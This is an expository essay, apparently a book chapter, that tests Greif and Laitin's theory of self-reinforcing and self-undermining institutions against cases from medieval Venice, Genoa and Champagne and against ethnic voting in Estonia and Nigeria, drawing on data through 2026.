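Elections of the doge reached their best-known form in 1268. The Great Council drew a committee of thirty by lot, and nine further rounds of nomination and lot-drawing followed before a candidate emerged. No committee could include two members of the same family, and nobody could vote on a relative. Clans did not know who would be voting, so they could not easily capture an election. The Venetians filled their other offices in simpler ways that also gave each member of the Council an equal chance of sitting on a nominating committee. There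 were many offices with short terms, so members of many clans held office at any given time. Committees checked that officials did not enrich themselves unlawfully.

According to Greif and Laitin, these rules held because each clan expected all the others to unite against any clan that tried to seize power. Each had reason to join in because it received a share of the profits of government, which it would lose if one clan took over. The share did not depend on how many soldiers a clan had, so clans had little reason to build towers or buy followers. The table lists the quasi-parameters Greif and Laitin describe in the two cities.

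| Quasi-parameter | Genoa | Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth from trade | Grew, and made the city a bigger prize | Grew, and gave each clan more to lose if the system fell |
| Clans' arms and followers | Grew as each clan kept pace with its rivals | Brought little advantage, so clans had less reason to build them up |
| Loyalty | Stayed with the clan | Shifted towards the city |
| Commoners | Gained wealth and patrons, and formed a faction | Had no clan patrons to help them form one |

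Trade grew in both cities, but had opposite effects on the government because of how the clans divided the proceeds.

Venice might have stayed at peace under less ingenious rules. Greif and Laitin think that force and wealth were spread more evenly among Venetian clans to begin with, and that the city had a series of able leaders. In the 1260s, 162 families held seats in the Great Council, and the largest share, that of the Dandolo family, was only 4.7 per cent. Anyone who tried to seize Venice would have faced many rivals, whereas a clan in twelfth-century Genoa had one main rival to defeat. But the council figures come from more than two centuries after the first limits on the doge, so the even spread may be partly a result of the rules. Two cities are too few to settle whether the rules made the difference.

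### The closing of the Great Council

Puga and Trefler give a less harmonious account of Venice. They study the colleganza, a contract in which an investor at home funded a voyage and a travelling merchant typically kept a quarter of the profits. It let poor men get rich through trade, and some of the newly rich entered the Great Council. Of the 162 families with seats in the 1260s, 47 had lost all of theirs by 1293–96, when 50 new families held 13 per cent of the seats.

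The older families tried to stop this. After several failed attempts, they won a vote in 1297 that gave control of elections to the Council of Forty, a smaller body in which they were strong. Men who had sat in the Great Council during the previous four years needed only twelve of the Forty's votes to return, while outsiders faced much greater obstacles. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could sit in the Great Council. Historians call these changes the Serrata, or closure.

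Venice's Council grew from an average of 415 members to about 950 with the closure, because the leading families admitted many potential opponents before closing it to newcomers. Of the 257 families in the Council in 1323, 107 had held no seats in 1293–96. Most of the narrowing of access came later, in trade. From the 1320s only nobles could bid for the state galleys that carried the most valuable goods. In 1495–1529, thirty men from seventeen families owned 38 per cent of the galley shares.

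Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241–61, 27 per cent of those from 1310–23 and only one of the 34 from 1324–42. All 34 came from a single notary, and commoners had appeared in only 16 per cent of his earlier contracts, so the overall figures may overstate the fall in 1324.

Whether this contradicts the claim that Venice's institutions reinforced themselves depends on what they were supposed to sustain. For Greif and Laitin, that was cooperation among the clans, which received order and a share of the profits in return. By that measure, the institution lasted even as access to it narrowed. The limits on the doge stayed in place, and the republic survived the plague of 1348, long wars with Genoa and the loss of much of its Far Eastern trade. Puga and Trefler say little about clan rivalry and describe their work as complementing Greif's.

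Some details of Greif and Laitin's account are open to doubt. They say that Venice's system prevented commoners from forming a faction, but in 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into the Great Council's chamber while armed supporters waited in the square outside. The authorities had heard of the plot and executed them that night. In 1310 a larger rising failed because a conspirator defected and a storm disrupted the attack. The historian Ruggiero attributes this rising to anger at the closure, Rösch to personal motives and Hazlitt to rivalry between clans. If Hazlitt is right, it was the kind of conflict that Venice's rules were meant to make pointless.

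The ruling families responded by creating the Council of Ten, which hunted down conspirators and from 1319 had its own police. After it crushed a doge's attempted coup in 1355, the violence subsided. Venice's peace therefore rested partly on repression and partly on each clan's expectation that the others would resist a usurper.

The profits did not stay evenly spread either. Many Venetian nobles became poor in the later fourteenth century, while a few families came to dominate the galleys. In 1367 the poorer nobles used their votes to require the Great Council's approval for government appointments, and later laws reserved certain jobs for them. This fits Greif and Laitin's argument that sharing the proceeds keeps people loyal, though by then Venice was sharing them through salaries for poor nobles.

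Venice's open Council of the thirteenth century, unlike the peace among the clans, did undermine itself. Newcomers grew rich and won seats under its rules, which gave the established families a reason to change those rules. Trade also had outside causes, such as the Byzantine emperor's grant of duty-free access to twenty-three ports in 1082, so the change was only partly endogenous. The established families could see that they were losing seats, and they acted deliberately, without waiting for a crisis.

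### The marriage test

Neither city's records directly measure whether people felt loyal to their clan or to their city, although much of the argument depends on it. Greif and Laitin proposed a comparison of marriages between clans, which would provide indirect evidence, but neither they nor Puga and Trefler made it.

Puga and Trefler analyse 6,959 marriages between noble families in Venice from 1400 to 1599, and find that the great families often married one another. The Contarini and the Morosini, for example, intermarried 52 times in the fifteenth century. But the records start more than two centuries after the creation of the Great Council, and the study has no Genoese marriages for comparison.

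These marriages would also be poor evidence that clans had become less important. Venetian nobles used them to raise money within a small circle and control the galley trade, which Puga and Trefler see as a step back towards kinship-based business. Marriages in Genoa are just as hard to interpret. After 1154 the della Volta clan married into both main clans and for a time helped to balance them, but it later joined the Carmadino faction.

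A fair test would compare how often people in each city married outside their clan with how often they would have done so by chance, given the sizes of the clans. The test for Genoa would need to cover the years before and after 1194, and some notaries' registers from that period contain marriage contracts. The test for Venice would need to start well before 1297, because after the closure nobles had a new reason to marry other nobles, whatever they felt about rival clans.

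## How growing trade weakened medieval merchant institutions

Trade made Genoa more valuable for its clans to control, and it also changed the institutions that merchants relied on abroad. Greif has studied two of these: rulers protected foreign merchants because they wanted their future tolls, and towns made their members pay foreign creditors so that they could go on borrowing. He argues that growing trade, which these institutions had encouraged, made the prospect of future business a weaker guarantee that rulers would protect merchants and towns would enforce debts.

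### The value of one merchant's custom

A medieval ruler strong enough to protect foreign merchants was also strong enough to rob them, and he could save money by not protecting them from mobs. Around 1241, in the English port of Boston, a Flemish merchant complained that an Englishman had not repaid a debt. English merchants then beat the Flemings and plundered their lodgings. In 1182 a mob in Constantinople destroyed all the Italian quarters. Merchants could seldom respond with force, because fortifications favored defenders and distant ports were expensive to attack, but they could stay away and deprive the ruler of their tolls.

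Greif works out when this threat is enough in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, the chapter on merchant guilds in his 2006 book. Suppose merchants in a port compete for customers, so that each of x merchants does 200 − x coins' worth of business a year. The city takes 10 per cent of this in tolls and spends 5 per cent on protection. Its discount factor is 0.8, so losing one coin a year from next year onwards costs it 4 coins today. If it leaves a merchant unprotected, it saves the 5 per cent, but he never comes back.

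| Merchants | Total trade | City's saving from abandoning one merchant | Future income lost if he alone stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,600 | 9.0 | 32.2 |
| 60 | 8,400 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| 86 | 9,804 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 87 | 9,831 | 5.65 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

Total trade is greatest with 100 merchants, but at that number one merchant's departure hardly matters to the city, because his customers buy from the others. Greif proves that when trade is at its most valuable level, merchants who act alone cannot protect themselves by threatening to leave, whatever the tolls, the cost of protection and the discount factor.

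Gossip protects merchants only a little. If every abandoned merchant had two friends who also stayed away, the city with 100 merchants would lose 1.8 coins but save 5. Greif proves that no fixed number of friends is enough, though his proof treats each merchant as negligibly small. In the example, a merchant would be safe if five others stayed away with him.

This arrangement would limit trade, but growth would not destroy it completely. If the merchants understood the figures, the 87th would stay at home and trade would stop growing. If they did not, and 100 came because earlier arrivals had been safe, the city would do best to leave twelve or thirteen of them unprotected. Those merchants would never return, and the city would again have reason to protect nearly all the rest.

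### Boycotts and guilds

If all 100 merchants stayed away, the city would lose 2,000 coins in future income, four times what it could save by protecting nobody. The Maghribi traders organised a boycott of this kind around 1050, when the ruler of Sicily raised their tariff from 5 to 10 per cent. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he gave way after a year.

That tariff hurt the Maghribi traders as a group. When a ruler abuses only a few merchants, the others may not hear of it or may disagree about who was at fault. They also have a selfish reason to keep trading. When fewer merchants are in port, the ruler values each of them more and is more likely to treat them well.

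A guild could spread the news and call a boycott. Greif finds that the announcement alone would be enough if everyone expected the city to cheat any merchant who traded during the boycott. He considers this implausible, since a city short of merchants would want to treat them well. In the example, it could credibly promise protection to 86 of them. The boycott would then cost the city only 39 coins, so it would gain by abandoning ten merchants, which saves 50.

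To enforce a boycott, a guild needed a hold over its own members. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, which a member would lose if the guild expelled him. Flemish rules of 1240 barred anyone who defied a boycott from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants. Genoa banned trade with Tabriz, in Persia, after its ruler seized Genoese goods in 1340. Tommaso Gentile, a Genoese merchant, then fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest route home, through Tabriz. His father had to justify the route to the city's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because he had carried no merchandise.

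German merchants in Bruges at first had no such hold over one another. Their association, the Kontor, won privileges from the city in 1252, but it consisted of whichever Germans were in Bruges at the time and could not punish them in their home towns. In 1280, after repeated abuses, the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg, returning two years later on new terms. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organised, but not those of the Germans.

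In 1284 several German towns boycotted Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to block food shipments. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns excluded its merchants from every Kontor. The Germans could now threaten one another with exclusion, and in 1307–09 they boycotted Bruges without the help of other foreigners. Bruges kept to the charters it then granted, and trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years.

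Relations broke down again around 1350, when Bruges would not compensate the Germans for losses they had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, put the Kontor under the authority of a common assembly. Two years later it began another boycott, with permanent expulsion as the penalty for any town or merchant that violated it. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the boycott, but Cologne refused, and in 1360 Bruges came to terms.

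Greif classes these changes as institutional refinements. Merchants still relied on the threat of taking their business elsewhere, and rulers still protected them for the tolls. The guilds and the Hansa made that threat believable at a larger volume of trade. Collapse would have meant that merchants abandoned Bruges or that the city stopped protecting any of them.

The best evidence for this explanation is that Bruges treated organised and disorganised merchants differently at the same time. But Bruges may have treated the Italians and Spaniards well simply because they were important customers.

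Many economic historians see guilds mainly as a way to win privileges and profits. Greif answers that this doesn't explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, or why trade then grew. In 1161, for example, Genoa and the ruler of North Africa signed a treaty that guaranteed the safety of Genoese merchants but reduced customs duty only slightly. Genoese trade there more than doubled. Guilds could have protected merchants at first and sought privileges later. Once the Hansa had secured its members' rights, it used its power to crush rival traders. As larger states took over the protection of merchants, guilds lost their original purpose.

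### A town answerable for its members' debts

Merchants also had to trust one another. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from distant towns bought on credit and sold goods for later delivery, often to people they might never meet again. No state had courts that could enforce such contracts across Europe, and local courts generally served the local elite. In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, a later part of the same book, Greif argues that what he calls the community responsibility system made this trade possible. If a merchant failed to pay a creditor in another town, the creditor's town could seize the goods of any of the merchant's fellow townsmen who were there.

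Suppose a lender can earn 10 coins' interest by lending 100 coins abroad, or 5 by using the money at home. The borrower makes a profit of 15 if he repays and 110 if he disappears with the money. Without the towns, nobody would lend. The lender doesn't know how the borrower has behaved before and can't warn his future lenders, so the borrower loses nothing by cheating. Even if everyone knew his record, he would cheat on his last journey before retiring. Lenders would therefore refuse to lend for that journey, which would leave him no reason to repay on the one before it, and so on back to the first, as with cooperation in the eroding game.

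If each town has a court that looks after its own members, a lender whose borrower cheats spends 2 coins on a complaint and his court spends 3 on checking it. The court then seizes the goods of everyone present from the borrower's town and demands 115 coins to cover the loan, the interest and both costs. The borrower's court spends 3 on its own inquiry, fines him 118 and pays the 115.

The borrower now gains 15 by repaying and loses 8 by cheating, so he repays, even on his last journey. The lender expects repayment, so he lends. If the borrower cheats, complaining costs the lender 2 coins and brings him 112, so he has reason to do it. A false complaint would cost him 2 coins and bring him nothing.

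The borrower's court could protect him by refusing to pay, but it also has to consider its other members. If 40 of them borrow abroad each year, they together earn a profit of 600 coins a year. At a discount factor of 0.8, this future profit is worth 2,400 coins, far more than a single debt. The lender's court could keep everything it had seized. If that came to 10 coins for each of 40 borrowers, it would gain 400 coins once. But its members make 5 coins more on each loan abroad than they could at home, and this extra future profit is worth 800 coins.

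Each court treats strangers fairly because it favours its own members, who would suffer for any unfairness. The system also makes up for the fact that an old merchant has no future trade to lose, because his town always has younger members who do.

Courts could also honestly disagree about whether somebody had paid. Foreign courts would have reason to invent debts if a town paid whenever they accused one of its members, and towns would have reason to deny real debts if nobody retaliated when they refused to pay. Greif infers that the system needed occasional interruptions of trade that hurt both sides and ended after a time. A treaty of 1214 between Pisa and Florence provided for retaliation if the judges could not settle a dispute. Greif counts 36 disputes, seizures or stoppages of trade in Florentine records from 1280 to 1298, involving as many as 25 cities.

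The system was widespread. By 1256, towns with 65 per cent of England's urban population had charters that allowed and regulated such seizures. Of the 44 surviving treaties that Florence made before 1300, 33 mention collective liability.

### How towns outgrew the system

At first the system reinforced itself. Towns had to know who their members were and be able to discipline them, so they defined membership clearly and strengthened their courts. Merchants abroad lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts, which helped lenders tell where a borrower came from.

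Growing trade also made it less necessary to seize goods. In the example, a town with one borrower a year has future profits worth 60 coins, too little to make it pay a debt of 115, so the lender's court also needs to hold goods belonging to members of the town. A town with 40 borrowers would pay just to protect its future trade. In line with this, a German law of 1231 gave merchants time to leave before anyone could seize their goods, and by the early fourteenth century Florence normally allowed a month.

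As trade and towns grew, it became harder to tell which town a person belonged to. Townspeople no longer all knew one another, and strangers knew enough about other towns to pass as members. People from the countryside around English towns could apparently claim to be townsmen, cheat a foreigner and go home, beyond the reach of the town court.

In 1275 the court of the St Ives fair in England summoned merchants from Leicester to answer for Thomas Coventry's debt, and they replied that he had never belonged to their community. Coventry soon appeared, said he was from Leicester and sued his accusers for damages. The accusers could not defend their claim, but argued that the court had no jurisdiction over them because they were Londoners.

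This could make default worthwhile even though the towns still wanted each other's trade. In the example, a borrower who cheats gains 110 coins and pays 118 only if the court can trace him. If the chance of being traced falls below about 80 per cent, he gains more on average by cheating than by repaying. A town could raise the fine, and some English boroughs did claim double compensation from members whose debts they had paid. But a larger fine does not help against a debtor who has fled. Between 1254 and 1298, Florence made at least twelve treaties with other cities that let each side detain the other's fugitive debtors.

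Greif also uses English debts to measure the decline. Merchants could register a debt with the royal chancery, which brought it under the common law, but this was expensive. The rolls contain one such debt for 1257, four for 1269 and 43 for 1271. Greif suggests that merchants were starting to pay for royal enforcement because collective liability was failing. However, the increase starts from a single entry, and he does not compare it with total lending.

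More trade also led to more disputes. Between 1302 and 1314, Florence granted at least 36 rights to seize foreigners' goods, suspended such seizures at least 13 times and suffered at least six retaliations. Greif acknowledges that he cannot tell whether disputes had been rarer before 1302.

He thinks people tried to abolish the system mainly because its costs and benefits fell on different people. A small merchant needed his town's guarantee to borrow abroad. A rich merchant could borrow on his own name and property, but foreign courts might seize his goods abroad for someone else's debt. People who did not trade suffered when disputes kept foreign merchants away.

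If this is right, large and varied towns should have turned against the system first, and rich merchants should have led the opposition. Greif finds some support for both predictions. During the thirteenth century, Florence's richest merchants took control of the city and made a series of treaties to move away from collective liability. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most cities in Tuscany, Lombardy, Romagna and the Marca Trivigiana agreed to abolish it. English merchants increasingly presented royal licences that freed them from liability for other people's debts.

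The evidence from London is weaker. Greif cites the city's exemption in the early 1130s as an early sign that large towns wanted to escape the system. But the king exempted Londoners while still letting them seize other people's goods. Any town, large or small, would have welcomed those terms, and London received them about 140 years before the decline that Greif is explaining.

Greif says only that the system may have undermined itself. He points out that it declined in several regions that shared no political or economic upheaval, which makes an outside shock a poor explanation. But his caution is justified, because medieval towns also grew for reasons unrelated to credit, and he does not estimate how much of their growth came from the system.

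### Where states replaced it and where they did not

In England, Edward I's government abolished collective liability for debt by the Statute of Westminster in 1275. A statute of 1283 acknowledged that merchants had become poorer because they could not quickly recover what they had lent. That statute and another in 1285 set up royal procedures based on individual liability and collateral. Greif argues that this succeeded because the commercial towns were gaining a say in Parliament, which helped them press for a new system and restrain the Crown from abusing it.

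The drop in lending after 1275 suggests that the old system was still useful when the government abolished it. The system had become weaker and less popular, but people had not simply stopped complying with it. Old practices also continued after the statute. Royal charters of 1284 and 1286 still allowed towns to seize goods for other people's debts. Community responsibility came up in 59 of the mayor of London's 139 letters on economic matters from 1324 to 1333, and still in 55 of 159 from 1360 to 1370.

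Italy had no king who could provide impartial courts. Its rich merchants turned to large family firms with branches and property abroad, which creditors could pursue directly. The cities kept collective retaliation mainly for robbery and other abuses of property, where rich merchants still needed it. Smaller merchants lost a means of borrowing from strangers.

In Germany the empire was breaking up, and collective liability was still common in the fifteenth century despite attempts since the thirteenth to abolish it. A merchant with an unpaid claim could also hire a lord with a private army to make a town pay. Frankfurt, which held a major international fair, was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

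The erosion of an institution does not determine what comes next. Similar pressures led to state courts in England and private firms in Italy, while Germany kept much of the old system and also had feuds.

### When success weakens a reputation

The two institutions suggest that an institution based on reputation erodes when its success reduces the rewards for keeping a good name. The protection of merchants fits this claim well, because each new merchant who arrived reduced what the ruler would lose by mistreating any one of them. The debt system fits it less well, because growing trade gave towns more to lose by refusing to pay. But cheats became harder to identify, and the rich merchants who controlled Florence might lose more through the system than they gained from it. The claim therefore has to be about the rewards to the particular people who keep an institution going, because an increase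 in the total gains may not reach them.

A group can be too small or too large for reputation to work well. Before the German towns joined together, most were too small to worry Bruges by boycotting it alone. Greif argues that the Maghribi traders faced both limits, since a group that was too small could not have punished a cheat effectively, and one that was too large could not have kept its members informed. Growth can therefore strengthen an institution at first and weaken it later, which is how he interprets the history of the debt system.

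These two cases give limited support for a general rule, because both come from medieval European trade and Greif wrote their histories while developing his theory. Historians have also challenged his account of how merchants enforced contracts.

### The courts at the Champagne fairs

The main challenge concerns the fairs of Champagne, a county east of Paris that was almost independent of the French king until 1285. Six fairs a year in four towns made Champagne the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast had earlier argued that private judges at the fairs kept records of merchants' conduct so that others could avoid cheats. Greif rejects this theory, partly because merchants could forge documents or trade through agents. He argues that the fairs depended on collective liability. In his account, the fair authorities gave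 up their legal power over visiting merchants, whose own consuls judged them. From 1260 the authorities could also exclude a defaulter's compatriots from the fairs if his home courts did not make him pay.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reject both theories. They find that the counts of Champagne ran a full system of public courts, in which bailiffs and provosts heard merchants' cases and a high court heard appeals. By the 1170s the counts had also appointed fair-wardens, whom Milgrom and his colleagues had mistaken for private judges. Merchants could also choose town or church courts. The priory of St Ayoul in Provins had jurisdiction for the first week of the autumn fair, and had so much business that it usually sat until midnight on the last day.

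They also dispute Greif's claim about consuls. Merchants from many places were using the fairs by the 1180s, but the first consuls appear in the records only in 1245–46. Only the Italians and the merchants of southern France are known to have had consuls with jurisdiction, and those consuls could settle disputes only within their own groups. The Flemings, who supplied much of the cloth, had none. In 1245 the count exempted some merchants from the wardens' authority, but he placed them under his own.

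Edwards and Ogilvie find only two mentions of a ban on a defaulter's compatriots before 1260, and neither concerned a debt between merchants. One guaranteed a loan to the countess of Flanders, and the other was a response to the robbery of merchants travelling to the Champagne fairs. By 1260 the fairs had flourished for eighty years. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants paid their debts because the courts could act against a defaulter while he was in Champagne, and if he fled he would have to give up the fairs for good.

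The later bans didn't work very well either. The wardens had to send at least three letters before they could threaten a ban, and foreign towns often ignored the letters. London put the wardens off for seven years over one request. Florence delayed for four years over another, and at one point replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

In his book, published several years before this article, Greif considered whether exclusion from the fairs could deter a merchant acting alone. He thought not, because an old merchant had little future trade to lose and a younger one could send an agent or a relative in his place. This is a real difficulty for Edwards and Ogilvie's suggestion, although a court that could seize goods during the fair would have reduced it.

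He also expected fairs without powerful local merchants to judge disputes between foreigners well, because no local traders would suffer if a foreign town retaliated. He thought the authorities had reason to enforce contracts because a successful fair was profitable. That reasoning fits princely officials, and his theory never required private courts, since the town courts it describes also use force.

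The dispute is therefore partly about who made the threats. When a Florentine merchant in London owed money to a merchant of Prato in 1299–1300, the mayor of London decided that there was no debt. The wardens threatened to ban London merchants, not Florentine ones. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that bans punished a court system for refusing to enforce a debt, not the debtor's community. Much as in Greif's model, London merchants would have suffered for their court's decision. But the model requires a community to answer for its own members, and the debtor was not a Londoner.

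Edwards and Ogilvie have the stronger case on the early Champagne fairs. They have evidence of public courts throughout the period, and Greif has no example of collective liability enforcing a merchant's debt at the fairs before 1260, although little is known about how the fair courts worked and a ban might have left no record. Greif's other evidence, from English charters and Florentine treaties, does not depend on Champagne.

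The fairs also seem to have declined because of a ruler's actions rather than self-undermining. Tax revenues from five of them rose to 8,383 livres in 1296, then fell to 3,320 in 1298–99 and 1,760 by about 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the fall to Philip IV of France, who had acquired Champagne by marriage. In January 1297 his officials arrested every Flemish merchant at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. He also extorted money from Italian merchants, and in 1303 he banned the export of wool and undyed cloth. Ogilvie argues in *Medieval Champagne Fairs* that the fairs flourished when rulers provided courts and security for everyone, and declined when rulers reserved these services for privileged groups.

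Greif reports that the French king blamed the fairs' decline on his own transfer of authority there to royal bailiffs, and restored collective liability in 1326. The fairs did not recover, so the lack of collective liability was probably not their main problem.

The rise in registered debts in England may have another explanation. Greif thinks that merchants turned to the Crown because collective liability was failing them, but they might have done so because royal enforcement had become more attractive, even if the old system was working as well as ever. To decide between these explanations, historians would need to know whether claims against towns were failing more often in the years before 1271. The Leicester case at St Ives is this sort of evidence, but it dates from 1275.

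## A 2004 forecast about ethnic politics in Estonia and Nigeria

Greif knew how Genoa's governments and the debt courts had ended before he modelled them. In 2004, he and Laitin also applied their theory to two existing institutions, predicting that voting along ethnic lines would persist in Nigeria and fade in Estonia. Because they made this forecast before the outcome was known, it is a better answer to the charge of circularity than another history would be. Laitin had done field research in both countries, so the theory's fit with their past proves little, and what has happened since is a fairer test.

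### Ethnic voting as an institution

Political scientists use the word cleavage for a social division that affects how people vote. In American cities, many people vote as members of a racial group. In France under the Third Republic, which ended in 1940, regular church attendance mattered more. Greif and Laitin use the term cleavage structure to describe which divisions matter and how much.

Greif and Laitin count ethnic division as an institution because it has every element of their definition. Rules settle who belongs to a group, as when Jews trace membership through the mother. Parties, churches and ethnic associations organise the groups. People also believe that ethnic differences are biological and matter more than any others in politics and business, a belief Greif and Laitin call everyday primordialism. No voter can change any of this alone. The institution produces regular behaviour,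 in which politicians promise their group favours in exchange for votes.

The exchange can easily be self-enforcing. When everyone else votes by group, a politician who campaigns on other issues attracts few votes, and a voter who backs another group's party can expect little from it.

In both countries, earlier governments had encouraged the belief. Britain ruled Nigeria through salaried tribal chiefs, so Nigerians who wanted something from the colonial government had to ask for it as members of a tribe. The Soviet Union, which took over Estonia in 1940, recorded each person's nationality in their passport, and people's jobs and property depended heavily on it.

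Economists often describe a country's ethnic mix with an index of fractionalisation, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. It equals one minus the sum of the squares of the groups' shares. The index is 0.495 for two groups with 55 and 45 per cent of the population, and 0.99 for a hundred groups of 1 per cent each. Most researchers treated this mix as a fixed cause of good or bad government. Leeson (2005) similarly complained that few had studied the connection between ethnic mix and government starting from institutions.

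Greif and Laitin reclassify the ethnic mix as a quasi-parameter, because people can assimilate, emigrate or flee, and ethnic politics may lead them to do so. Suppose a minority makes up 30 per cent of a country, so the index is 0.42 and a party that wins every minority vote gets 30 per cent. If a third of the minority gradually joins the majority, the index falls to 0.32 and the party can win at most 20 per cent. Ethnic campaigning then becomes less rewarding, although nobody has changed the rules.

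### Oil money and the Estonian language

At independence in 1960, Nigeria had three regions, each with a party for its largest group: the Hausa in the north, the Yoruba in the west and the Igbo in the east. In 1967 the Eastern Region, whose leaders objected to the formula for sharing the new oil revenue, tried to secede and lost a three-year war. Several smaller groups then gained states of their own, bringing the total to twelve. Each state received a basic allocation to run its government, largely from federally collected oil money. Any group that could show it differed from the people in control of its state therefore had a claim to its own state and income. By 1996 there were 36 states, almost all dominated by a single group.

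The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the city of Warri. The Itsekiri controlled the local government, and the Ijaw and the Urhobo fought them because each wanted a separate local government with its own federal budget.

A Nigerian who gave up a minority identity would thus lose a claim on oil money, and no group had the prestige that might attract others to it. Greif and Laitin expected the ethnic mix to stay the same. They also expected ethnic voting to survive even if Nigeria abandoned federalism or oil became less important.

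This last step is doubtful. The mechanism depends mostly on oil and federalism, which they class as outside conditions, and without them a separate identity would be worth much less. An unchanged quasi-parameter is also not evidence of reinforcement, because they define reinforcement as the institution becoming self-enforcing in a wider range of conditions. Better evidence of reinforcement is that smaller and smaller groups demanded states once they saw what a state was worth.

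When Estonia regained its independence in 1991, about 30 per cent of its people were Russian-speakers, mostly from families that had arrived after 1940. Most did not qualify for citizenship and could vote only in local elections. At first this exclusion united them in opposition. But they recognised the high status of Estonian language and culture, and as long as Estonians kept winning elections, a young Russian-speaker could do better by learning Estonian and joining the majority than by staying in the losing group. Access to European institutions made this more attractive, as did the unitary state, which gave Russian-speakers no region of their own to govern.

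People who learned languages easily would learn the language first, and later a whole generation might grow up fluent in it. Greif and Laitin expected the ethnic division to matter less as the two populations became harder to tell apart, and perhaps to be replaced by a division by class.

Only part of this process is self-undermining. Ethnic voting contributes when it keeps Estonians in power, which makes theirs the group worth joining. Europe and the unitary state would draw Russian-speakers towards Estonian regardless of how people voted.

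### More people register as Estonian

Ethnic identity in Estonia has moved in the direction Greif and Laitin expected. According to Statistics Estonia's *There are people of 224 different ethnic nationalities living in Estonia*, the number of Russians fell from 328,864 in 2018 to 276,125 in 2026, while the number of Estonians rose from 905,677 to 932,603.

Age explains some of this decline. Russians make up 30 per cent of residents aged 65 to 74 but 11 per cent of children under five. Residents can also change their recorded ethnicity, and 23,686 people changed theirs from "Russian" during the three years in which the number of Russians fell by 31,298.

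*Nearly 6,000 Russians became Estonian with a single click last year* (ERR News, the public broadcaster's English service, 2026) reports that 5,782 people switched from Russian to Estonian in 2025 and 1,060 went the other way. The most common age for changing ethnicity was 17, which fits the idea that the young would go first. Ene-Margit Tiit, a professor emerita at the University of Tartu, saw the switches as a sign that being Estonian carries prestige, which is close to Greif and Laitin's explanation. In Ida-Viru, the mainly Russian-speaking county in the north-east, the Estonian share of the population rose from 18.5 to 20.9 per cent between 2022 and 2026. Statistics Estonia attributed the rise mainly to changes in recorded ethnicity, according to ERR News' *Minister sees no threat in people changing their ethnicity*.

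A changed record is weak evidence of a changed identity, because people can change it in a few clicks without giving a reason. Raivo Vetik, a political scientist at Tallinn University, points out that the person's sense of identity may stay the same. A survey of 1,991 stateless residents, most of them Russian-speakers, suggests something in between. Only 21 per cent identified as Russian, while 44 per cent preferred "Russian-speaking Estonians".

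Figures on language are harder to use, because the forecast depends on whether Russian speakers also speak Estonian, and data on mother tongue do not show this. Russian is the mother tongue of 366,251 residents, 90,000 more than are recorded as ethnic Russians. Estonian citizens now make up 82.2 per cent of residents, Russian citizens 5.5 per cent and people of undetermined citizenship 4.3 per cent. The number of Russian citizens fell by almost 10 per cent between the end of 2021 and October 2025 (ERR News, *Number of Russian citizens in Estonia down 10% over five years*). But naturalisations of Russian citizens peaked in 2023 and have since been much lower.

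Contrary to the forecast, the index of fractionalisation rose slightly, from 0.413 in 2018 to 0.423 in 2026, counting only Estonians, Russians and Ukrainians. It rose because the number of Ukrainians almost tripled after Russia's invasion. Had that number stayed at its early 2022 level, the index would have fallen to 0.381. The index is a poor measure here because it counts Russians and Ukrainians as separate groups, whereas Greif and Laitin treated Estonia's Russians, Ukrainians, Belarusians and Jews as one Russian-speaking minority. Most of the newcomers are also not citizens and cannot vote in national elections.

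### Russian-speakers still vote together

*Doubling Down* (Kramer 2023) describes how the Centre Party rose in the 1990s by bringing together disaffected citizens, above all Russian-speakers. If ethnic voting were fading, the gap between the party's support among Russian-speakers and among ethnic Estonians should be narrowing.

At the 2023 parliamentary election, the party's support among voters of other nationalities, most of them Russian-speakers, fell to 40 per cent. Aivar Voog of the polling firm Kantar Emor said in ERR News' *Expert* that this had raised hopes of greater political diversity, but that by January 2026 these voters were again a homogeneous bloc. The table gives the firm's results, taken from ERR News' *Ratings* (2026), *Ratings* for November 2024 and, for the last two rows, *Emor ratings*.

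| Poll | Centre support, other ethnicities (%) | Centre support, ethnic Estonians (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 43 | 4 | 39 |
| November 2024 | 58 | 5 | 53 |
| January 2026 | 72 | 12 | 60 |
| October 2026 | 63 | 9.5 | 53 |
| November 2026 | 71 | 13 | 58 |

In 2021 the party had the support of 50 to 60 per cent of other ethnicities and 11 to 14 per cent of ethnic Estonians, according to ERR News' *Center Party could also benefit*. The gap then was 36 to 49 points, so on this measure ethnic voting is stronger now than before the war.

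Each poll covers about 1,450 people, and the minority part of the sample is small, so the eight-point rise between October and November 2026 may be mostly due to chance. The firm also polls only citizens, which leaves out many of the Russian speakers who have probably assimilated least.

Only about 2 per cent of Russians re-registered as Estonian in 2025, far too few for assimilation to explain the rise in the Centre Party's share among the minority from 43 to 72 per cent within two years. Assimilation could raise that share without anyone changing their vote if Russian-speakers who feel Estonian stop counting themselves in the minority and those who remain are more loyal to the party.

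In ERR News' *Analyst*, Voog blames the party's historically poor total in 2023 on low turnout among other ethnicities. Turnout alone does not explain why the party's share of the minority vote also fell, and a voter who stays home has not necessarily assimilated.

The local elections of October 2025 followed the same pattern. The Centre Party, which has long relied on Russian-speaking districts of Tallinn such as Lasnamäe, won 41.3 per cent of the city's vote and 37 of its 79 council seats, according to Estonian World's *Estonia's local elections redraw power lines in Tallinn and beyond*. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the party then formed a city government with Isamaa, a national-conservative party. Party leaders can evidently form coalitions across the ethnic divide even when most Russian-speaking voters do not vote across it.

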